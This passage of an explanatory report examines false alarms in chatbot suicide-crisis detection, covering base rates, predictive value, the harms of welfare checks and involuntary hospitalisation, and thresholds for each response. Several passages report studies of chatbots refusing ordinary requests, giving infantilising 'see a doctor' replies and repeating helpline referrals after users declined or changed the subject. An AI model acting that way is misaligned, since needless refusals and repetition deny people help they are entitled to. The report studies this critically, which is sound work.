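When crises are rare, a very small error in estimating specificity can make the forecast badly wrong. Nelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's general-purpose moderation model, which missed 523 of the 900 crises, though its categories did not cover every type of crisis in the test. It wrongly flagged only one of the 900 harmless messages, so its specificity was 0.999, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.000. Across that interval, the number of false alarms among the million users ranges from almost none to about 6,000. An operator can't know from only 900 harmless messages where in that range the number will fall.

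The rule of three gives a minimum size for such a test. To support the strict setting's false-alarm rate of 0.2%, an operator would need to run about 1,500 harmless cases with no false alarms, since 3/1,500 is 0.2%. If some false alarms occur, which is far more likely, the test must be larger. The cases must also resemble real traffic, including fiction, song lyrics, grief and jokes about exams.

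One way to get enough of them is to run the detector on live traffic before launch with all escalations switched off, and count the flags. Even without anyone reading the flagged cases, the count puts a ceiling on the predictive value, because the detector cannot catch more crises than there are:

PPV ≤ prevalence / share of cases flagged

The loose setting flags about 2.3% of users. If only 0.15% are in crisis, no more than 6.4% of the flags can be correct, even if the detector catches every crisis. An operator who wanted a predictive value of 50% could therefore rule out this setting immediately.

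### The price of near-perfect recall

A claim of near-zero misses means little without the false-alarm rate. In the comparison by Nelson and colleagues, NVIDIA's NeMo, another general-purpose model, flagged all 119 messages about violence towards others, but it flagged 903 of the 1,800 messages in total. Of the other 784 flagged messages, 564 showed some other crisis and 220 were harmless, which is almost a quarter of all the harmless messages in the set. With only 119 cases of violence, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity starts at 96.9%, even though it missed none.

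Catching the last few crises usually adds the most false alarms per crisis, because the people concerned write much like everyone else. Suppose the operator in the running example lowers the threshold below the loose setting until the detector catches all 1,500 people, and specificity falls to 0.90. The detector would find the last 50 people but raise 77,883 more false alarms, over 1,500 for each of them. The fall to 0.90 is an assumption, but the filter's specificity on NVIDIA's harmless messages was only 0.859, and it still missed seven crises in NVIDIA's data.

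### Messages, conversations and people

A user may send 100 messages in a week, and the detector can make a mistake on any of them. If it wrongly flags 2.2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of a harmless user's 100 messages is 0.978¹⁰⁰, or about 11%. About 89% of harmless users would therefore have at least one message flagged. In the running example, that would be about 890,000 people instead of 21,967.

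False alarms concentrate on certain people. A novelist may send many dark scenes, and somebody who jokes about dying of boredom will probably do it again. Suppose that 5% of harmless users write such messages and the detector flags 40% of their messages, but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The average is still 2.2% per message, but after 100 messages each, about 22% of harmless users would have had a flag, compared with 89% if errors were independent. In the extreme case, the detector would flag every message from the same 2.2% of users and none from anyone else, which is what the running example in effect assumes.

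Repeated scoring also reduces misses, since a person in crisis may write several worrying messages and the detector needs to catch only one. An operator who escalates on any flagged message has in effect set a lower threshold for people than for messages. The forecast should therefore use error rates measured on the unit that triggers the response. If parents can receive at most one notice a week, that unit is a week of one user's messages.

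Prevalence also has to match the unit being flagged. OpenAI estimates a prevalence of 0.05% for messages and 0.15% for users, using a broader definition for messages. At the loose setting, the message estimate implies that about 2% of flagged messages would be flagged correctly. But one person can send several flagged messages, so the operator can't tell from this percentage how many people it would disturb.

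Health systems face the same problem when patients return for repeated visits. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of suicide in the 90 days after each outpatient mental-health visit. In their validation data, suicide followed 710 of 3,754,137 visits. A patient who made three visits in the 90 days before death would count three times, so 710 is not the number of people who died. To calculate uncertainty, Coley and colleagues resampled patients instead of visits, which kept each patient's visits together. Treating the visits as unrelated would have made the results look more certain than they were.

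### Adding up evidence over time

Instead of escalating on any one message, an operator can keep a running assessment of the person. In the simplest version, the operator starts from the odds of a crisis in the whole population and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The starting odds in the running example are 1 to 666. If a user makes a remark that is 20 times more common among people in crisis than among other users, the probability rises to about 2.9%. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength raises it to about 37%. Together, the two signs might justify a strong response that neither would justify alone.

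The multiplication is valid only if the second sign adds new information. Another chapter of the same novel adds almost none, and a system that counted each chapter in full would keep raising its estimate of the probability that a healthy novelist was suicidal. Evidence also goes out of date, so a statement from last night should normally count for more than one from three months ago.

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 also carry evidence forward, but as short written notes, and OpenAI has not described a similar formula for combining them. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when to create them and how long to consider them. Besides the 50% and 39% gains on suicide and self-harm already mentioned, safe responses in simulated cases of harm to others improved by 16% within long conversations and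 52% across separate ones. OpenAI gave no starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect several later conversations. If a summary records a fictional character's suicidal thoughts as the user's own, the user may get cautious replies to ordinary questions for as long as the summary is kept.

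OpenAI also compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. This is some evidence against widespread overreaction, but it doesn't replace a false-alarm rate, which OpenAI did not publish. If the summaries led to needless caution with one user in 200, about 5,000 people in the running example would be affected, but an average over everyday chats might not show it.

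### The same arithmetic in health records

Researchers have studied base rates for longer in health records than in chatbots, and with real outcomes. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. When a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that marked the top 5% of scores as high risk.

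In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the algorithms identified 45% to 46% of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Specificity was 93% to 95%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who went on to have the outcome, was 6% for suicide, 17% for self-harm and 9% in studies that combined the two.

Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was much higher in case-control studies (82%) than in cohort studies (46%). Case-control studies compare people who have had the outcome with people who have not, often in equal numbers. Sampling equal numbers also inflates any predictive value calculated directly from the sample, as it did for the emotional-support model above. When Spittal and colleagues applied a realistic prevalence of 2.1% to the case-control results, the predictive value for self-harm was 16%, no better than in the cohort studies.

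They also calculated how often flags from an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best of their pooled results, would be correct over a year in different populations. For suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Among people who had left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17% of flags would be correct for suicide and 66% for another episode of self-harm.

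Even those better figures count events over a full year. A hospital deciding whom to call this week needs a forecast for a shorter period, when fewer events occur. About 6.5% of people discharged from a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the pooled studies achieved, the predictive value falls from 58% over a year to 30% over four weeks.

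In the data that Coley and colleagues used, suicide followed only 710 visits. Flagging the top 5% of visits by predicted risk would produce about 188,000 flags, so at most 0.38% of them could be correct. Flagging the top 1% would raise that maximum to 1.9%. Spittal and colleagues list a predictive value of 13.9% for this model, which is hard to reconcile with either maximum. With the 39.2% sensitivity they list beside it, the model could have flagged only about 2,000 visits, or 0.05% of the total. The entry is probably a mistake, and if so it makes the algorithms look slightly better than they are.

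Spittal and colleagues rated most of the 53 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias, and only three as having a low risk. They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment, and that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm should instead have a needs assessment and follow-up care.

That conclusion does not transfer directly to chatbots. A detector that reads messages looks for distress that somebody has already put into words, which is easier than predicting a death from diagnoses and prescriptions. The Verily filter's figures for suicide give a likelihood ratio of about 44, more than four times the best pooled result from health records. But a chatbot's users are mostly people with no known risk, and at a prevalence of 0.15%, about 94% of the people flagged by a detector with that ratio would not be in crisis.

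## What unnecessary interventions do to people

Depending on the response it triggers, a mistaken flag can take a few seconds of someone's time or put them in a locked ward for several days. Most research on these responses covers people who were in distress, because researchers usually recruit through mental-health charities, crisis lines and hospitals. The effect on people who were never in crisis therefore often has to be inferred.

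### Changed replies and helpline messages

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They asked about refusals, including softer replies that steer the user elsewhere. Many of these refusals ended with generic advice to seek professional help. Participants rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as the midpoint. On average, they expected slight harm in the short term (3.49) and almost no effect in the long term (4.07). The examples came from news reports and Reddit posts, which favour bad experiences, and most participants were rating someone else's conversation.

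In one false alarm, an interviewee told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than a couple did when he was young, and it replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this "infantilizing" and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. Another man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on it.

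Annoyance of this kind is easy to find, but there is less evidence that people leave. Tang and colleagues interviewed six users, and only one clearly described switching. She moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals that mostly concerned her religious practices. This is one person's recollection, and we can't estimate from it how many users leave because of a helpline message.

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental-health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, although some of the chatbots had recommended one. One respondent went to sleep after getting frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

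If all 53 respondents had seen a helpline number, the rule of three would put the share of people who call at no more than about 6%. But the survey did not collect chat transcripts, so the number who saw one is unknown. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, and only four said they turned to the chatbot because of active suicidal thoughts. Most were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% went on to use a coping technique, seek professional care or talk to someone they knew, even without calling a helpline.

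People often do not act on referrals from other services either. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports that participants found a smartphone tool moderately satisfactory but made little use of crisis resources. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, includes a study of 654 callers whom an American crisis line had referred to health care. By the follow-up interview about two weeks later, 42% had gone, including 77% of those already in treatment and 26% of the rest. Operators should therefore not assume that every correctly triggered banner leads to help, even if each mistaken one does little harm.

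Measuring abandonment requires records of what people did. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) uses conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service with human counsellors. The researchers counted a texter as disengaged if the counsellor's last message contained a phrase such as "haven't heard from you" or ended with unanswered questions. They deliberately selected 1,000 conversations so that half ended this way, so 50% is not the service's abandonment rate. The method also cannot show whether a texter stopped replying because they felt dismissed or for another reason, such as falling asleep.

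A chatbot company could better test whether the banner makes people stop writing by showing it to a random half of users who score just below the current threshold, then comparing how many in each half stop within the next few minutes. Everyone who would normally see the banner would still see it. No chatbot company appears to have published such a comparison.

The harm may also depend on how often the chatbot repeats the message. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined outside help up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it. All 17 chatbots recommended help at the start, but Claude Opus 5.5 kept doing so through an average of only 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.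 When the user then changed the subject to medieval history, the chatbots made another referral in 54% of conversations.

For someone the software has misread, that could be the difference between one unwanted message and more than ten. Dropping the subject at once is risky for a person in crisis, because the chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal took a middle course and asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues used no human participants, so their audit cannot show which approach makes people leave. Every script also began with a real disclosure, so the audit does not show how long a chatbot would keep warning the exhausted thesis writer.

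### Human review and notices to school or family

Human review exposes private writing to a stranger, and a mistaken flag can leave a record that outlasts the review. The writer may never find out about the exposure, which makes the harm hard to study unless something goes wrong. Newsday describes one such case, in which reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press were investigating school surveillance and accidentally gained access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents through a records request. The files had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them.

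The best figures on false alarms in schools come from an Associated Press analysis of alerts that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received from Gaggle, a company that monitors pupils' accounts (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). The district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework.

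The officials' judgments imply a positive predictive value of a little over one third. That figure covers every kind of alert, including nudity and violence, so it is not the predictive value for suicide. It also covers only the alerts that remained after an earlier check, so the software's own flags were presumably wrong more often. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained safety staff remove false positives before a school hears about them, although a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do this work.

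Some of these mistakes led to little more than an awkward conversation. Gaggle flagged one Lawrence student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff called photography students to the principal's office over suspected nudity in pictures that the software had already deleted from their accounts. In Vancouver, Washington, a student had to explain a short story with a mildly violent scene. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that alerts there concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. One counsellor welcomed the alerts as a way to meet students she didn't know, so a false alarm may sometimes do a little good.

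The consequences can be far worse when a school passes an alert to the police. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her complexion replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, ordered a psychological assessment and moved her to an alternative school for 20 days. The alert concerned a supposed threat to others, not suicide, and state law required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school had not used the product as intended.

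Alerts can also lead to involuntary psychiatric examinations. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Officers said these led to 72 cases under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental-health evaluation without the person's consent, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye does not report how many of the 72 children were in danger, so the examinations may have saved some of them and frightened others who did not need one. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told her that a very high share of children remember such examinations as traumatic, but gave no figure.

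Lawrence received more than twice as many alerts in ten months as Polk County's programme did in four years, so the two districts were probably counting different things. Another school cannot assume that one in seven of its alerts would end in an examination.

The evidence of benefit is no stronger. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 student lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital-rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself and keeps secret how its monitoring works.

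When the notice goes to a relative or partner, the main risk is that this person is part of the problem. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% of respondents had turned to the chatbot after a distressing event in a relationship, often with somebody who would normally have supported them. One respondent had nobody to turn to except a boyfriend, who was the cause of the distress. Another was LGBTQ+ and had not told family or friends, who lived in a homophobic area. A notice to a relative could have started the conversation this person was trying to avoid.

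These respondents were adults explaining why they chose a chatbot, not people whose relatives had received a notice. Their accounts show that the danger is plausible but not how often it occurs. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature reduces the danger by letting adults choose the contact and by leaving out the chat text. A teenager with a linked parent account has less choice. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens used invented teenagers and measured whether alerts arrived, so they cannot show what a real parent would do next. Setting this threshold well would require data on punishment, violence or eviction after mistaken notices, which no operator appears to publish.

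### Welfare checks

Officers on a welfare check may meet someone who is frightened, intoxicated or holding a weapon. Tang and colleagues cite media reports of families who asked for mental-health help and got a police response that ended badly. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings, which began in 2015, recorded signs of mental illness in roughly one in five of the people killed.

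That proportion does not show how risky a welfare check is. Many of the shootings began with other kinds of calls, and the United States has no national count of welfare checks to divide the deaths by. Injuries, handcuffing and arrests are even harder to count. An operator therefore has good reason to treat death or injury as a possible result of a mistaken check, but has no reliable rate for either.

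Facebook could have supplied some of the missing data. In 2017 it began using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos. Staff reviewed the flagged cases and could contact emergency services. That November, the company said the programme had led to more than 100 wellness checks in a month. A year later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the past year.

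The company did not publish how many of those people were in danger when somebody arrived, or how many visits ended in hospital, injury or arrest. Without those figures, the total of 3,500 visits doesn't show whether the programme was good or bad. If nine in ten visits found a person in danger, 350 were unnecessary, but if only one in three did, more than 2,300 were.

In the running example of a chatbot with one million weekly users, even the strict setting raises 1,997 false alarms a week. If every flag sent police to the user's home without human review, the chatbot would cause nearly 4,000 unnecessary visits in two weeks, more than the number of people Facebook's programme helped responders reach in a year.

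### Involuntary hospital care

A visit can end with police taking the person to hospital, where a physician decides whether to keep them against their will. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines these decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. It covers 16,630 patients' first evaluations, all of adults under 65, between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Physicians ordered hospitalisation in 78% of cases, initially for up to five days.

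Comparing hospitalised patients with released ones would be misleading, because physicians try to keep those at greatest risk. If more of the hospitalised patients died, their illness could be the reason. If the death rates were equal, hospital care might have saved many high-risk patients or done nothing.

Emanuel and colleagues got around this by using the partly random assignment of patients to physicians. A physician who finishes a case takes the most urgent patient on the list, or the one who has waited longest if several are equally urgent. Physicians differ considerably in how readily they hospitalise people. Those at the 5th percentile hospitalise 64% of their patients, and those at the 95th hospitalise 93%. Two similar patients who arrive during the same shift can therefore get different decisions by chance.

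Suppose, for example, that one physician hospitalises 900 of 1,000 patients and another hospitalises 700 of 1,000 similar patients. If the first would hospitalise everyone the second would, they disagree about 200 people per 1,000. If two more of the first physician's patients die, those two deaths must come from the 200 they disagree about, so hospitalisation raised that group's risk of death by one percentage point. The full method, instrumental variables, applies the same reasoning across 424 physicians. It leaves out each patient's own case when calculating how readily their physician hospitalises people, and compares patients only with others from the same hospital and rotation.

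Among patients whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would release, hospitalisation raised the rate of death by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, or one additional death for every 100 of these patients hospitalised. It also raised the rate of violent-crime charges from 3.3% to 5.9%. A simple comparison of hospitalised and released patients found no significant difference in either outcome.

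These judgment-call patients made up about 43% of the sample. The result does not apply to people whom every physician would hospitalise, for whom a hospital stay might prevent deaths. The MindSite News headline, *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, is therefore too broad, although the article explains that the research concerns roughly 40% of cases.

The design assumes that patients were assigned to physicians close to randomly. Patients' characteristics predicted whether they went to hospital but not which kind of physician they saw, which supports this assumption. The design also assumes that the emergency physician affects later outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise, which is harder to verify. It helps that a different team treats patients on the ward, but an emergency physician who is quick to hospitalise might also talk to patients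 differently. Finally, the design assumes that physicians differ only in how many patients they hospitalise, but they may also disagree about which patients are dangerous.

The number of deaths is small as well. The judgment-call group contained about 7,150 people, so the estimated rates imply roughly 80 deaths in three months if all had gone home and 150 if all had gone to hospital. The measure combines suicides with overdoses, some of which were probably accidents, so it does not show that suicides alone doubled. One passage in the study also attributes a rise of about one percentage point in the death rate to a ten-point increase in a physician's tendency to hospitalise. This is probably an error, since it would make the effect about ten times larger than the main estimate.

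A plausible explanation for the harm is that hospitalisation disrupts people's work and housing. In the year before their evaluation, 56% of the patients had worked, and hospitalisation reduced employment and earnings. It also increased homeless shelter use among people who had not used a shelter in the previous year. A few days on a ward can be enough to lose a job, and losing a job can lead to losing a home. Emanuel and colleagues found no evidence for another explanation, that patients lose their tolerance to drugs in hospital and overdose after they leave.

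The study does not measure the harm of a welfare check, because the released patients had also gone through an emergency evaluation, usually after police brought them in. Any harm from that experience affected both groups. These patients were also not much like ordinary chatbot users, since the reported concerns included a suicide attempt in half of the cases.

A novelist whom police brought in by mistake would be more likely to go home than most of these patients. But physicians keep 78% of the people they evaluate and often disagree about whom to keep, so an operator cannot rely on the hospital to correct a detector's errors. Lowering the threshold for welfare checks would also send physicians more people with weaker signs of danger, whose cases are more likely to be judgment calls.

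### Fear of the response and concealment

People may stop telling anyone that they are suicidal if they expect it to lead to police or a hospital stay. Tang and colleagues interviewed a psychologist who said that clients often get upset when she has to escalate their case, and that some decide not to tell her anything again in case she calls the police. One user avoided the 988 Lifeline, the American national crisis line, because she feared a welfare check and a loss of privacy, and she associated even a banner showing the number with the police.

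More direct evidence comes from a survey, published in 2020 by the psychologists Blanchard and Farber, of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist. About 70% said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. The survey included only people who had hidden such thoughts, so it doesn't show how common hiding them is.

Other findings suggest that the effect has limits. Participants in the ResourceBot study rated their comfort with answering questions honestly at 4.30 out of 5 on average, though they had volunteered for research and the tool only offered resources. In Allegheny County, hospitalisation did not noticeably change patients' use of outpatient care or whether they took their medication. Even if patients lost trust in clinicians, many kept their appointments, though they may have been less honest at them.

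A person can also conceal suicidal thoughts from everybody except a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 in February 2025. For months she had told a ChatGPT persona called Harry about her struggles, while her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her reasons for not telling anyone else are unknown, so her case is not evidence that she kept silent for fear of hospital. An alert from the operator might have brought somebody to help her, but if she had expected one, she might have written nothing.

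In the running example, concealment could cancel the benefit of the loose setting. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one raises the number of crises caught from 1,050 to 1,450, provided that the same 1,500 people keep writing about their crises. If each flag brings a police visit, and 30% of those people hear about the visits and stop writing about suicide, the loose setting would catch only about 1,015, fewer than the strict setting caught before. The two settings would catch the same number if about 28% stopped writing, assuming that the strict setting itself deters nobody.

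The operator would probably not notice the loss. Measured sensitivity would still be 97%, because it covers only people who disclose something. A fall in flags could look like an improvement in users' mental health.

### The dispute over rescue without consent

Crisis lines disagree about whether counsellors should ever send emergency services to someone without that person's consent, a practice known as non-consensual rescue. The 988 Lifeline requires its centres to do so when a counsellor believes someone is at imminent risk and has no less intrusive way to keep them safe. The rescue may include tracing the person's location and sending police. The Lifeline has said fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support line run by transgender people, does not call the police or emergency services without the caller's consent.

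The case for the 988 policy is clearest when an attempt has already begun. A caller who is losing consciousness cannot give meaningful consent and could die while responders wait for it. Even before an attempt, a short interruption could save somebody who would later be glad of it, because the wish to die may pass quickly. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that most people who attempt suicide think about it only briefly beforehand. Their own results do not count against rescue during an attempt, because almost any physician would hospitalise a person at that point.

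The best argument for Trans Lifeline's approach is that it reaches people who would otherwise not call. Someone who has had a bad experience with police or a psychiatric ward may speak honestly only to a service that promises not to send them back. A counsellor who keeps the caller talking can still help with a safety plan, find a friend to come over, or ask again whether the caller would accept an ambulance. A police visit can also be more dangerous for some callers than for others, and transgender people may have particular reason to expect hostility. The Allegheny results support this approach for judgment-call cases, since hospitalisation made those patients more likely to die.

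The two sides' policies would save different people, and neither side has the numbers needed to tell which would save more. Suppose that 10,000 people would call a line that promised never to send anyone without consent, and that a rescue policy would save five of their lives. If the policy also kept 5% of them from calling, and a conversation would have saved one in every 100 of those who stayed away, five people would die as a result, cancelling the gain. The rescue policy would save more lives overall only if it deterred fewer callers than that. This calculation leaves out deaths and injuries caused by the rescues, which would strengthen the case for the promise.

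Measuring the deterrent effect would require finding people who never called and asking them why. Until someone does that, the evidence for non-consensual rescue is strongest for cases where an attempt is under way, and much weaker for cases where trained people would disagree about the danger.

An automated detector is in a weaker position than either crisis line because its score doesn't show whether the person has a plan, is alone in the house or would accept help. A counsellor can ask about each of these and change course after each answer. Even the 988 policy, which permits rescue without consent, expects a counsellor to try cooperation first, so it doesn't support sending police because of a score alone.

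## Calculating a threshold for each response

The harm of a mistake differs so much between responses that no single false alarm rate is acceptable for all of them. For each response, an operator can calculate how likely a crisis must be before responding does more good than harm on average.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a case has a probability *p* of being a real crisis. Let *B* be the expected benefit of responding to a real crisis and *H* the harm of responding to someone who is not in crisis, measured in the same units. On average, responding gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *H*, so it is worthwhile when

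*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The threshold *t* depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*. If helping one person in crisis is worth four unnecessary responses, *t* is 1/5, or 20%. If it is worth 49, *t* is 2%, and if it is worth 999, *t* is 0.1%. The formula already accounts for missed crises, because missing one means losing *B*. Adding that loss separately would count it twice.

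The message in the opening example scored 46. If the scores are calibrated, a response to it is worthwhile whenever *H* is less than about 85% of *B* (0.46/0.54). A banner easily meets that condition, but a police visit meets it only if it would help the suicidal writer somewhat more than it would harm the exhausted thesis writer.

*B* is the chance that the response improves the outcome, multiplied by the value of the improvement, minus any harm the response does to the person in crisis. Equating *B* with the value of a life overestimates it, because *B* includes only what the response changes. If a response with a break-even probability of 2% works half as well as expected, that probability rises to 3.9%. If *B* is zero or negative, no probability is high enough to justify the response. That may be true of involuntary hospital care for many of the judgment-call patients in Allegheny County,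 since it increased deaths among them.

### How much follow-up helps

Some of the better evidence on *B* concerns follow-up contact between staff and people at risk. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) draws on a meta-analysis of nine randomised trials, in which such contact reduced suicide attempts by 17% (95% interval 3% to 29%). Six of the trials used postcards or telephone calls, and three used home visits by nurses. In a meta-analysis of ten trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, the reduction was 53%, or 39% without one outlying trial.

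Ross and colleagues modeled a cheap package of safety planning and follow-up calls, taking its practical details from a trial among military personnel who had had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt. In that trial, 99.4% accepted the offer. Participants wrote a safety plan at the first meeting and then received an average of 3.7 calls over six months. The 17% reduction came from the nine trials of follow-up contact, so it does not directly measure what this package achieves. It is also weak evidence about the effect of a banner with a helpline number, which leaves the person to make the first call.

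Suppose 100 people in crisis each have a 10% chance of attempting suicide in the next year without help, so about 10 of them would make an attempt. A 17% reduction would prevent 1.7 of those attempts, and a 53% reduction 5.3. An operator who assumed that every correct flag prevented an attempt would overstate this part of the benefit of follow-up calls by a factor of about 60, and would set the threshold far too low. Relief from distress also belongs in *B*, even for people who would never have made an attempt, but the trials' figures for attempts do not include it.

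### Net benefit in the running example

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one number:

net benefit = true positives / *N* − false positives / *N* × *t* / (1 − *t*)

*N* is the number of people scored. The last term, *t* / (1 − *t*), equals *H* / *B*, so it converts each false alarm into a fraction of a correctly handled crisis. A net benefit of 0.001 per user means the detector does as much good as catching one crisis per 1,000 users with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

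In the example of one million weekly users, the loose setting catches 1,450 crises with 21,967 false alarms, and the strict setting catches 1,050 crises with 1,997 false alarms. The table compares the two settings at three break-even probabilities.

| Break-even probability | Unnecessary responses worth accepting per crisis | Loose setting | Strict setting | Respond to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
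| 0.1% | 999 | +0.00143 | +0.00105 | +0.00050 |
| 2% | 49 | +0.00100 | +0.00101 | −0.019 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.0040 | +0.0006 | −0.25 |

At 0.1%, which might suit a banner, the loose setting is clearly better. At 2% the settings are about equal. At 20%, which might suit a forceful response such as a welfare check, the loose setting is worse than having no detector. Its false alarms would do enough harm to cancel the benefit of the 1,450 crises it catches and of about 4,000 more.

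Moving from the strict to the loose setting flags 400 more crises and adds 19,970 false alarms. Only 2.0% of the extra flags are correct, so the two settings are equal when *t* is near 2%. The loose setting is better below that, and the strict setting is better from there up to 34.5%, its positive predictive value. Above 34.5%, the operator should not use either setting to trigger the response. If *t* is below about 0.005%, the operator should offer the response to everyone, for example with a permanent link to helplines in the menu.

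Lowering a threshold is worthwhile only if enough of the *additional* flags are correct, so an operator who looked only at positive predictive value could choose the wrong setting. If *t* were 4%, the loose setting would have a positive net benefit, because 6.2% of its flags are correct. But the strict setting would have a higher net benefit, because the loose setting's extra flags would do more harm than good.

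Each response therefore needs its own threshold. The same detector could show banners at the loose setting and alert a reviewer at the strict one. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* similarly uses two thresholds for a score that measures the risk of a suicide attempt. It recommends a cut-off of 6 for ordinary screening and treats a score of 9 or more, roughly the top 5%, as high risk.

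The right threshold can also differ between two people with the same score. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that no single threshold is best for every use of a model. For instance, they suggest a clinician might require a higher risk before admitting a patient with a lot of support at home. Admission would benefit that patient less, so *B* in the formula is smaller. Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis.

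### Thresholds calculated for health care

Ross and colleagues simulated prediction models of different accuracy to find how accurate one would have to be for its use in American primary care to be cost-effective. In the simulations, flagged patients got an extra appointment and an offer of either follow-up calls or therapy. An intervention counted as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. A QALY is one year in full health, and years in poorer health count for less.

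| At a specificity of 95% | Safety planning and calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care cost per person, after a $76 evaluation | $96 | $1,088 |
| Minimum sensitivity (95% interval) | 17.0% (7.4% to 37.3%) | 35.7% (23.1% to 60.3%) |
| Minimum predictive value for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Minimum predictive value for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

Therapy prevents more attempts, but it requires a more accurate model because each false alarm costs much more. The death figures are lower than the attempt figures only because the simulation assumed that 8.81% of attempts are fatal. Since 8.81% of 0.8% is 0.07%, both figures describe the same group of patients.

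A model can meet these minimums even if most of its flags prevent nothing. Ross and colleagues estimated that a model with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity, used to target calls, would prevent 5.9 attempts and 0.52 deaths a year per 100,000 patients. It would flag about 5,000 of those patients, so the programme would evaluate and call roughly 850 people for each attempt prevented and nearly 10,000 for each death prevented. It would cost about $1.7 million per death prevented, before savings on treating attempts. The programme can still count as good value because preventing one death may add decades of life.

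Applying the minimums to other responses would be a mistake. The inputs include the cost of seeing and calling people whom the model flags wrongly, but no loss of quality of life for them. That may be reasonable for a friendly call from a clinic, but indefensible for a police visit. The minimums also apply to the average flagged patient, so a programme that only just met them would probably include many lower-risk patients whose calls were not worth the cost. The loose setting's predictive value was misleading for the same reason.

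The loose setting's predictive value of 6.2% is the share of flagged people who are in crisis, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.8% minimum, which applies to suicide attempts. If 10% of people in crisis attempted suicide within a year, and everyone else did so at the rate in the simulation, the predictive value for attempts would be about 0.8%, barely enough even for calls.

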